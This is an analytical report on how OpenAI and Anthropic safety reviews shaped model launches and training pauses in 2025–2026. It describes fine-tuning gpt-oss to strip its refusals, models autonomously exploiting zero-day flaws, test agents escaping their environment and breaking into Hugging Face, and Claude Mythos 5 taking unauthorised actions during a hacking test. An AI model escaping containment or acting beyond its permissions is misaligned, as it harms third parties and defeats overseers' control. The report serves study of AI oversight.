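Critics complained in April 2025 that OpenAI trained only older, weaker models on dangerous material to see how harmful they could become. OpenAI later did this training with gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how researchers imitated an expert attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing. They first rewarded the model for answering harmful requests, until it refused almost none. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser and data from experts, and another on hacking challenges. The biology version still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" threshold, on all but one of the company's own biology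 tests.

The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or hacking, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang also checked the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as most urgent. The changes improved the tests and made the write-up clearer but did not alter the model, which OpenAI released on 5 August.

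The review also compared gpt-oss with open models that were already available. OpenAI added two strong competitors, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, when they came out during the review. It found that, on most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. The extra danger from releasing gpt-oss had therefore shrunk during the review, even though no one had made the model safer.

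Of the five launches, this one came closest to a yes-or-no decision. If the model had been rated High, OpenAI could not have relied on filters, because its own researchers had shown that a determined user could remove the model's refusals. It would probably have had to keep the weights private or find an excuse to ignore its framework. The model was not rated High, so OpenAI did not have to choose, and we don't know whether the Safety Advisory Group could have stopped the release.

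### Claude Mythos Preview and a danger outside the framework

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview much more heavily in April 2026, offering it only to selected partners. Anthropic's main stated reason was that in tests the model had on its own found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. The partners could use the model to repair software before attackers had anything similar.

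Anthropic's formal risk assessment would have allowed a wider release. It covered known and new chemical or biological weapons, misbehaviour by the model itself, and the automation of research. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe remained low, and for new weapons it expected this to hold even if everyone could use the model. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgement on these risks, but hacking was not one of them. In describing the release decision, Anthropic wrote only that "we decided" to limit access, so it is unclear whether the safety staff asked for the restriction or the executives thought of it themselves.

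Readers of *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about what this meant. One interpretation was that the framework had failed to control the release. A commenter replied that Anthropic might have been dealing with a specific danger that the framework didn't cover. Both points are fair. Anthropic deserves credit for being more careful than its rules required, but the rules gave no protection against the most alarming thing its testers had found, and executives could have chosen to sell the model instead of withholding it.

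Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* compared the decision with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. He thought both were reasonable, but OpenAI had acted on a general worry about what people might do with generated text, whereas Anthropic had seen its model break into real software. He wrote that "it would be chaos" if anyone with a credit card could have used the model.

In June Anthropic began selling the filtered Fable models to the public while keeping Mythos for vetted organisations. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company kept this split through version 5.2 and also extended its partner programme to about 150 more organisations. Its reviewers, or whoever first wanted the restriction, changed how the company sells its best models for at least the rest of the year, but did not keep those models' abilities off the market.

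### GPT-5.6 and the White House

The pressure to limit GPT-5.6 came from the US government. Two White House offices, which advise the president on cybersecurity and on science, asked OpenAI to offer the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati reported that Altman told staff about the plan on 24 June. The limited preview began two days later.

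OpenAI's own rules would have allowed a full launch. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the strongest version found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not put together a complete working attack by itself, which kept it below the "Critical" threshold. The company had also used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for ways around its safeguards.

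OpenAI said it limited the preview because tests could not capture every way people might use the model, which made a phased release sensible, and because the government had asked it to. It added that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending against hackers. This objection suggests that OpenAI would have chosen a wider launch without the government's request, though perhaps not an immediate release to everyone.

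Officially, OpenAI could have refused. A White House official told Mills that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies" and that an executive order of 2 June barred compulsory licensing. The order instead set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to show the government a powerful model up to 30 days before a wider release. But Fortune (2026) compared OpenAI's case with Anthropic's. The government had just used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models offline, so OpenAI's executives had a recent example of what officials could do to a company that displeased them.

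*ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI scheduled the general launch for 9 July, after technical testing and talks with officials. The case shows that outsiders can get a company to accept a conditional release that its managers publicly dislike. It provides very little evidence about the influence of OpenAI's safety team, which had already judged the model's safeguards itself.

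### Why companies add conditions

Safety frameworks encourage this pattern. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical forum post about Opus 4, points out that a company promises to hold back a risky model only until it has sufficient safeguards. A reviewer who proves that a model is dangerous therefore gives the company a reason to build a filter, and once the filter is good enough, the framework provides no further reason to wait.

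Companies can also add many safeguards after training has finished. Anthropic could produce a public version of Mythos 5.2 mostly by adding filters, without training a new model. In 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent model as High for biology and still released it, because the company controlled the servers and could watch for misuse. Filters are less useful when the danger comes from the model's own behaviour, such as breaking out of a test environment, because the damage may happen before release. That helps explain why OpenAI's response to Astra in 2026 included stopping some of its training.

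Refusing to launch a finished model is also expensive. If a model costs $1 billion to train and should then earn $3 billion, cancelling it before training gives up $2 billion of profit, but cancelling it afterwards gives up all $3 billion because the training money is already spent. A filter and a short delay might cost $100 million, so executives will almost always want to try that first.

Companies may be right to change a launch instead of stopping it. Suppose that releasing a model without safeguards would do $10 billion of harm on average, and that a filter would prevent 90% of it. If the model with the filter would bring in $2.9 billion, releasing it is better than cancelling it, because the remaining harm is only $1 billion. But if the filter prevents only half the harm, the remaining $5 billion exceeds the revenue and cancelling is better. The right decision depends on how well the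 filter works, and the company that estimates this profits if the estimate is high. Other people also suffer most of the harm, so a company that considers only its own losses might launch the model even with the weaker filter.

Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic had raised $14 billion by the time of the Bloomberg Businessweek profile, and Amodei said, "You can't really fight the market head-on." He hoped instead to show competitors that a careful company could succeed, which would be difficult without selling products.

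Reviewers also have their own reasons to prefer setting conditions on a launch to blocking it. If they raise a worry that further tests do not confirm, as happened with Claude 3.7, the company loses a few days and will probably listen next time. But executives will remember for years if reviewers demand that a model be cancelled and a rival then releases a similar one without trouble. Asking for a condition such as a filter also gives engineers a problem they can solve. When Google's reviewers recommended blocking Bard altogether, their manager removed the recommendation.

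Reviewers might have stopped some models much earlier, when cancelling would have cost less money, without losing influence. Anthropic says its risk assessments also inform decisions about whether to continue training. As an early safety measure, OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount from several biology collections, though its researchers later found that the cut had made little difference to the model's abilities. We know about that measure because OpenAI released the model. If safety staff had persuaded the company to abandon gpt-oss halfway through training, there would have been no model card, and outsiders would probably have assumed that the model was not good enough to release.

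Published cases therefore make refusals look rarer than they are, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much. A company isn't entitled to credit for models it may have abandoned, since it could describe a few of them, with dates and reasons, without revealing how to build anything dangerous.

### Success or second best

Conditional releases can be seen as successes because a review is meant to make a model safe enough to use. Amodei compares AI companies with aircraft makers in the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. An aircraft maker that finds a fault usually redesigns the part rather than abandoning the aircraft, and inspectors aren't powerless just because most designs eventually fly. Anthropic's conditions were also substantial. For Opus 4, it accepted extra computing costs and annoyed some legitimate users before it knew the protections were necessary. It kept Mythos Preview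 from most paying customers, although its framework would have allowed it to sell the model. A safety team that secures such conditions without conflict may have more influence than one that occasionally blocks a launch but is otherwise ignored.

A sceptic would argue that reviewers who can only advise have to take what executives offer, and that over time they may stop asking for more. Aircraft inspectors, by contrast, can get a maker to redesign a part because they can keep the aircraft on the ground. If reviewers expect a request for a six-month delay to fail, they will ask for a filter and a two-week delay, and the company can then say that it followed their advice. On this view, the lack of refusals shows only what reviewers thought they could get. In February 2026 Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause, which made it harder for reviewers to ask for a long delay. Purnell, in *Anthropic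 drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers*, called the change one of the industry's most dramatic policy shifts.

Outsiders could more easily tell whether reviewers have influence or are settling for what they can get if companies published both what reviewers first asked for and what they got. Without that, the best evidence is what a company does when a condition conflicts with the launch date. If it waits until the safeguard works, the reviewers have some influence. If it accepts a weaker safeguard to keep the date, they are probably settling. It also matters whether the company chose the condition before it knew the test results, when it had less reason to choose a convenient one, and whether it later relaxed the condition because of new evidence or because customers complained.

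The Opus 4 launch does well by these standards. Anthropic decided on the protections before it had the final results, and under its framework, uncertainty was a reason to use them. But the protections were ready in time, so they never visibly conflicted with the launch date. With Claude 3.7 they did conflict, and Anthropic moved the date, but only by days and with the chief executive's support. The gpt-oss delay was longer, and Altman announced it without setting a new date, which is a good sign. But the model had already missed one deadline for other reasons, and the tests produced the result OpenAI wanted.

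Mythos Preview is the strongest evidence that a company will give up sales when it has no adequate safeguard. Anthropic offered similar abilities to the public only after it had built filters for them, and it still limits the less restricted version to vetted users. The review seems to have worked, or at least executives seem to have used good judgement, but the case does not show that safety staff could have obtained the same restriction from executives who disagreed. Amodei does not want the public to depend on such judgement. In his essay, he cites Mythos Preview as proof of how much is at stake. He proposes compulsory outside testing for four dangers, including hacking, and a government power to block releases that pose unacceptable risks.

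There is no published evidence that an executive accepted a condition they had opposed in the four launches that the companies controlled. That makes the more favourable reading plausible for Anthropic in 2025 and 2026, when its leaders seem to have wanted many of the same things as its reviewers, but it does not answer the sceptics' main point. GPT-5.6 was the only case in which a company accepted a limit while saying publicly that it disliked the arrangement, and the request came from a government that had forced a competitor's models offline earlier that month.

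## The pauses of August to December 2026

Safety concerns altered five launches between February 2025 and July 2026, and in each case the company already had a model to release. Starting in August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also paused work on models they were still building or had not yet begun to train. These pauses are harder for outsiders to notice than a missed launch date, and news reports often confused training with release.

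### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves) escaped the environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had deliberately lowered the agents' safeguards for the test. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* counted at least three escapes from OpenAI's test environments in three weeks. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that Redwood Research, an outside group OpenAI brought in afterwards, concluded that the agents had been trying to get a high score and had no plan beyond that.

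OpenAI reported in August that it had immediately stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon allowed a restricted form of code execution again, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. Before the pause, its monitoring had concentrated on models in use by staff and on the largest training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

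Two employees had warned top executives about security by email months earlier. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that the executives ignored the warnings and told the employees the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. OpenAI has since said it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

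OpenAI kept to its schedule when its own staff warned of a danger, and stopped far more work once the danger had become an attack on another company. Much like the testers of GPT-4o two years before, the employees had a worry they could not yet prove, and acting on it would have taken time before a launch.

### Astra, from the first warning to the launch

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached that conclusion the night before. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only the goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company was pausing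 all internal work on Astra except work that already met its stricter security standard. Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, including some of Astra's training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It gave no exact dates, but the pause followed the July attack and seems to have ended by 18 August, when the company described it in the past tense. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

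That day OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and built working attacks from them. OpenAI still planned to release the model soon because it believed the safeguards now reduced the risk enough. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a simulation from the hardest tasks in the test that had led to the July attack. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of the trials, while Astra never did.

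The simulation's result is encouraging, but it concerns a kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI already knew about and had trained Astra to avoid, so it is weaker evidence about whatever incident comes next. OpenAI conceded that some risks remained, and at first offered the most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that these limits would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to repair their own software.

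The launch followed within about a week. OpenAI had released Astra by 8 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so the release came at most about a month after the first warning. OpenAI had not announced a launch date before it slowed down, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that month was delay.

It is also unclear how much of this OpenAI's rules required. Axios reported that the framework obliged OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, and the text partly supports this. OpenAI had promised to halt development of a model that reached Critical until it had specified safeguards for the work. It acted when it could not rule out Critical, which was more cautious than waiting for proof. But the promise sets no minimum length for a halt, and OpenAI judges when the safeguards are good enough.

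The rule about Critical models also did not cover the July attack. OpenAI had never rated a model Critical before Astra, so every model involved was below the level at which the company had to stop development. The halt on running code and using the internet, which disrupted OpenAI's research more than any other halt, began before anyone had warned about Astra. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

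OpenAI did not name the people who made the decisions in its three posts about these events. It also did not mention the Safety Advisory Group, which under OpenAI's rules assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, or the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, though both may have been closely involved. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, argues that those promises cover such decisions, including how quickly to resume training after a partial fix. If it is right, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI is accountable for restarting training as well as for the launch.

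### Whether Astra was the first

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of hacking concerns. Other coverage repeated the claim. OpenAI had already held back GPT-2 over safety concerns in February 2019, so Astra was not the first model delayed for safety, though the claim is easy to misread that way.

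Even the narrower claim needs qualification. Four months before Astra, Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public mainly because of its hacking ability, which surely counts as slowing a release. In June, OpenAI itself had limited access to GPT-5.6 for about two weeks after US officials raised security concerns.

The Next Web cited precedents in biology, writing that OpenAI had tightened its controls in June as its models neared the top threshold, and that Anthropic had done much the same. OpenAI's post of 7 August gives a different date for its biology measures, June 2025, and a lower threshold, High, which is one level below Critical. The measures were stronger safeguards, more testing and outside experts, and OpenAI did not list a pause among them.

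Astra still seems to be the first model whose *development* a leading company publicly slowed because of how well it could hack. Anthropic was probably pausing some of its own training at about the same time but had not yet told anyone.

### A veto over training runs

OpenAI paused again in late September. The Chinese technology site IT Home, in *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), reported on 29 September that OpenAI had stopped training its latest models as reports grew of AI agents reaching sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly. IT Home did not give the length of the pause or name who ordered it. On 4 October, The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) still described the company as pausing its training. Much less is known about this pause than about those in August. For example, it is unclear whether OpenAI stopped all training or only the riskiest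 runs.

OpenAI published new guidelines for reinforcement learning safety cases on 28 September, coinciding with the report of the pause. In the safety case for a run, the training team has to explain how it will keep the model from learning bad behaviour, how it will confine the model if that fails, and how it will notice if the model misbehaves anyway.

A colleague not involved in the case then writes the dissenting report. According to 卜 (Bu Shuqing), this person looks for weaknesses in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to reply. The case then goes to a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Whoever leads the run is also held accountable for the safety case in their performance review. The company should have a plan ready for pausing every run that relied on the case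 if someone later finds a problem that undermines it, such as a new security flaw.

Mowshowitz proposed giving four groups a veto over launches, but all four would have relied on the same report. This design addresses that weakness by giving the reviewers a second document from someone whose task is to find the mistakes. Even if the research head badly wants the run to go ahead, either of the other two veto holders can still stop it.

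The weak point is again that the reviewers, the head of safety and the chief scientist, work for the chief executive, who could replace either of them for refusing too often. The Safety and Security Committee, whose members do not work for him, gets access to the safety cases. This could help a great deal, because the committee has until now depended on what managers chose to tell it. The committee could then learn of a dangerous run, but only the executives could refuse it beforehand.

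The guidelines are not yet settled rules. OpenAI wrote that safety documentation "should be required" before a run continues, but called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Bu and IT Home both report that the company had begun to apply the guidelines and expected to revise them. An employee could therefore cite them in an argument with a manager, but would have trouble showing that a manager who skipped a step had broken company policy. The guidelines also came a month too late for the large run that OpenAI restarted on 28 August. No reviewer is publicly known to have used the veto.

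In October OpenAI fired three safety employees, including one who had been helping to build this system. Jasmine Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme, and Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three deny leaking to the press and say they stayed within their jobs when they dealt with outside groups. They write that during the investigation "internal policies were being developed in real time". They believe their dismissal has made colleagues afraid to speak.

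The letter gives one side of an employment dispute, and the dismissals may have been justified. Either way, colleagues who are unsure what gets people fired will probably write milder dissenting reports. Those reports are useful only if employees are willing to write that a run the company badly wants is unsafe.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and then resigned, also doubted that more rules would be enough. He argued in The Atlantic on 3 October that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". According to The News International's summary, he thought OpenAI's problem was its culture, in which launches followed one another too quickly to allow enough care. OpenAI replied that it kept strengthening its safety and security practices.

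### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

Outsiders could not establish who was doing OpenAI's testing while the company was adding reviewers. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, the month of the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI denied the report.

Both accounts could be true in a sense. A company can move a team's members into other departments, as OpenAI did with Superalignment in 2024, and keep the name for a smaller group or for a function that several groups share. OpenAI hired a new head of preparedness in early 2026, so at least the title was in recent use. A list of the team's members before and after July would settle most of the disagreement.

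Testing at OpenAI continued in August. Someone there measured Astra's hacking ability, recognised within days how serious the results were, and got the company to announce them. OpenAI's September post mentions a "preparedness evaluation" that combined automated tests with expert assessments, but not a Preparedness team. The alarms in its research clusters go to the "safety, security, and research teams".

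That offers some reassurance that the tests will be run, but less that anyone is responsible for objecting. The 2023 framework at least made one named team responsible for the tests. If several departments now share the work, each can do its part well but assume that another will raise the alarm. Research staff also have a direct interest in keeping their runs going. On the other hand, a small separate team can be easy to ignore, and researchers who receive the alarms directly may learn to take them seriously. The dispute matters mainly because a threat to stop work carries more weight from a known group with a leader than from scattered individuals.

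### The pause Anthropic disclosed afterwards

Anthropic at first said it did not need a pause like OpenAI's because its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for one, Axios reported on 19 August. This position made Anthropic look better than OpenAI, which had just admitted losing control of its agents.

About two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it had paused training of its own unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan reported that the pause followed two incidents the company had disclosed in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a hacking test run by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic blamed what it called "motivated reasoning", in which the model kept reasoning as if it were in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was connected to the live internet.

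A pause that had lasted several weeks by the start of September must have begun by about the middle of August. Anthropic was therefore very probably pausing, or had just finished a pause, on 19 August, when it told a reporter that its safeguards made such a step unnecessary. It may have meant only that it did not need to stop as much as OpenAI had. Still, anyone comparing the two companies that week would have wrongly concluded that only OpenAI had paused.

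Anthropic used the pause to block most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and to build a tool that ends a task when a model seems to be trying to escape. Since April, it had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the two companies' pauses "a good first step". He wanted pacing that others could predict and verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Roon, a popular commentator on AI, wrote on X that next time the companies should act before they lost control of anything. Anthropic says it did this in November.

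### What Anthropic delayed in November

On 30 November Dario Amodei published a long essay on slowing AI development, and journalists disagreed about what he had announced. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described a six-week delay to a public release, and Eadicicco reported a pause in releases. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, wrote for the Associated Press that the company was delaying training. Fortune's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported both a paused release and delayed training.

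In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November until January, a delay of six weeks or more. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced the passage on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

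Amodei also described two separate steps, which CyberScoop quoted but conflated with the delay to pretraining. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. It had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting staff use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Reports that Anthropic had paused releases were therefore correct, but any that said this pause lasted six weeks were wrong.

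Amodei said that no incident caused the delay to pretraining and presented it as a choice to meet a higher standard. The timing suggests that Anthropic had decided on the delay before the public controversy of late November. By 24 November, when more than two dozen sources described employees' fears about unreleased models, the company had already replied that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model.

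Anthropic's written policy did not seem to require the pause either. Since February, the company had promised to delay a highly capable model in only two situations, one of which was when the company had a significant lead. Amodei described a race in which American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". Anthropic had argued in February that a company in a close race could not usefully promise such a delay, but it was now doing something close to that, voluntarily and alone.

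Amodei would say that a six-week delay is consistent with his opposition to a general halt in AI development, because it leaves Anthropic in the race. He still considers a general halt neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he believes that it can be built safely. He also believes that rivals copy a careful company when it starts to win over their recruits and customers, so a delay may do some good even if no other company has agreed to one. This argument is reasonable for short delays but gets weaker as they get longer, and six weeks may be about the longest delay it can justify.

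Some readers wondered whether the delay was real. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and been about to spend the time on later stages of their training anyway. If so, it would have given up very little by delaying. Another commenter replied that using such a public statement as cover would be so egregious that someone inside the company would expose it. The chance of exposure gives some protection against a deliberate fake, but employees would have nothing to expose if the delay just happened to fall in a convenient month.

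It is therefore uncertain how far the delay will set Anthropic back. If rivals are three months apart, losing six weeks halves the leader's advantage. But pretraining comes early, and a company can recover some of the time by rushing reinforcement learning or testing, which would be bad for safety. Investors did not seem worried. Nolan reported that shares in Anthropic, which had been listed on the stock market for eleven days, rose about 7% when trading opened after the announcement, though one morning's trading can't show why. Moving staff may set the company back more than the delay. Anthropic had reassigned dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely, and it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

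### Who could have forced a pause

| Pause | Who decided | Written rule | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops work that runs code or uses the internet, July | OpenAI, naming no individual | None cited | "Great cost and delays" to research, together with later security work |
| OpenAI pauses Astra work below its security standard, from 7 August | OpenAI, naming no individual | Preparedness Framework | Part of the same delays; a later release |
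| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks and its largest run until 28 August | OpenAI, naming no individual | Framework covers Astra, but not the July attack | At least two weeks of training on its newest models |
| OpenAI pauses training, late September | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Anthropic pauses training of unreleased models, about August | Anthropic, naming no individual | None reported | Several weeks |
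| Anthropic delays pretraining, November to January | Anthropic; its chief executive announced it | Voluntary | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic pauses general releases and limits internal use, autumn | Anthropic; its chief executive announced it | Voluntary | Later launches for some models |

Only the pause in Astra work that fell below the security standard followed fairly directly from an existing rule. Even then, if the executives had been unwilling, the safety team would have had to persuade them. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends and the chief executive decides, so an executive who wanted to carry on could have argued that the evidence fell short of Critical or that the safeguards were already adequate. A rule like this is most useful to staff when the evidence is overwhelming. The executives had many reasons to agree to the Astra pause: the test results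 were alarming, the company had just been through the July attack, and its chief scientist had signed a public letter about slowing down.

In August, staff got a stronger power over work already under way than any they had over launches. Under the 30-minute rule for top-priority alarms, the teams on duty can stop an activity without first convincing a chief executive that the danger is real. Somebody still had to act to stop the run in August, but under the September guidelines a run stops automatically if nobody acknowledges such an alarm in time.

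However, this power covers only a particular activity in which monitoring has caught a problem. A tester could not use it to stop the company from training a more capable model, and managers can restart the work once they are satisfied.

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer might be able to force a pause by withholding approval. Anthropic has not reported the officer doing so in any of the three cases. The officer or worried staff may well have persuaded Amodei to delay, but he wrote "we" throughout his essay, which does not show whether the delay was his own idea.

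The closest thing to a test of what happens when executives are unwilling to delay a launch came before any of these pauses, when the two OpenAI employees sent their emails, without success. The September guidelines might have helped them by requiring an answer to a dissenting report, since executives can ignore an email. It is unclear whether such a report would have persuaded the head of safety to use a veto to delay a launch.

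### Why the decision moved from the launch to the laboratory

For most of the period since 2019, a company could reasonably assume that the danger from a model began at launch, because a model that only writes text can do little harm until people outside the company ask it for something harmful. But an agent that can hack and use tools may do damage as soon as someone gives it a task, and a large training run gives it an enormous number of tasks before launch.

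The models in the July attack were, unusually, more dangerous in the laboratory than on the market, because researchers had removed protections that customers' versions kept. OpenAI later tested the safeguards its public products had at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in. Even the strictest launch review would have come after the harm.

Another reason is that the weights could be stolen. A thief could use the model without the company's filters, and the company could not get the weights back. Anthropic therefore wanted better security before pretraining began, because the weights become valuable during training. For the same reason, it remarked that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

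Companies also use their best models to build the next ones. Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve the abilities of later ones, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei calls this a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. He wants lawmakers to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models.

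A two-week wait is a real improvement on the 24 hours for which Anthropic first kept Mythos Preview from its staff. It would not slow research much. Suppose a company trains a new leading model every 120 days and can do nothing useful while it waits. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12%, and a 90-day wait by 75%. The actual effect would be smaller, since researchers can keep using the older model while they wait. Anthropic also decides which models count as advancing the frontier, and could exempt one by calling it a minor update, much as Altman allegedly exempted GPT-4 Turbo from review by the joint board with Microsoft.

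The written rules still only partly cover models before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published two months before the July attack, applies its risk process to released models, but to internal ones only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight. By 18 November OpenAI was describing safeguards for each stage: containment during research; testing and close monitoring during internal use; and protection against misuse after release.

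The launch decision still matters, since Anthropic paused releases in the same season and OpenAI restricted Astra's hacking tools at release. But moving the decision to before training changes who can influence it. Cancelling a training run before it starts wastes less money than cancelling a finished model, which should make executives more willing to listen. However, fewer people know about the run, and no customer is waiting for the result. Outsiders can at least test a model released without a launch review, but a skipped training review may leave no public sign unless the model escapes.

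## How outsiders can check a claimed veto

When a company says its safety staff can stop a launch, it could mean that a rule gives them the right, that they have used it, or that their decision would stand even if the chief executive wanted to launch. A published rule can show that the right exists, but not that anyone has used it. A delayed launch can show that the staff have used it, but if the executives were content to wait, the delay doesn't show whether the staff could have forced them to.

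A safety team's veto is tested only when the team wants to delay or block a launch and others in the company want to proceed. Companies have little reason to publicise these disagreements, so outsiders usually have to rely on evidence produced for another purpose, such as a court case or a dispute with a regulator.

### Ranking the evidence

| Evidence, weakest first | What it can establish | Main weakness |
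|---|---|---|
| Company statement | The company claims a right, or says it delayed a model | The company chooses what to mention |
| Published rule | The right exists, and who holds it | The company may ignore or rewrite it |
| Dated system card | Which tests were finished by launch | It rarely includes the reviewers' recommendation |
| Agreement with a regulator | The right exists and is costly to abolish | It doesn't show use |
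| Insider's account | A disagreement took place, and how it ended | It gives one side, often anonymously |
| Internal document | What the reviewers recommended, and when | Outsiders usually see only a selection |
| Sworn testimony | Use, and sometimes a disagreement | It covers only what the lawyers asked |
| Inspection by outsiders with access | All three claims, if they can see decisions and publish | The company usually sets the terms |

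This order is rough because the best evidence depends on the claim. An agreement with a regulator is better proof that a right exists than any insider's account, but an insider can describe a fight over a launch that wouldn't appear in the agreement. A complete document can also be better evidence than testimony, as both versions of Google's risk evaluation of Bard would be if they became public.

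Company statements are the weakest evidence of a veto, even when they are true. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, from February 2025, mentions that the Safety and Security Committee can delay a release, but not whether it had ever done so.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised concerns. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quoted Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Because a named safety official described a particular fault in a particular model, the statement is good evidence that staff concerns can delay a release at OpenAI. But it leaves out who made the decision and whether anyone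 argued for launching. It also came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when OpenAI had a reason to look careful.

Sworn testimony is among the strongest evidence because witnesses can be punished for lying and the other side's lawyers can ask follow-up questions. Without Musk's lawsuit, the public would probably not have heard Mira Murati's account of the Deployment Safety Board. According to AI Directory's summary, she said she made sure the disputed model went through the board anyway.

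### What Zico Kolter has said about OpenAI's committee

The SSC is the best case for testing this ranking because its chair has answered the same question both to a reporter and in court.

Zico Kolter, who leads OpenAI's safety committee, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). Days before the interview, the attorneys general of California and Delaware had made the committee central to their agreements with OpenAI. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy nonprofit Encode, told the same reporter that OpenAI's new commitments could be a very big deal or just "words on paper", and that nobody yet knew which.

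Kolter had to answer questions on 12 May 2026 as a witness in Musk's lawsuit. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which he said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also asked many other times for information or more data before its final review, which delayed the model too, and that it had met no pushback. Lopatto and Field (2026), who followed the trial from the courtroom, also reported the two formal requests.

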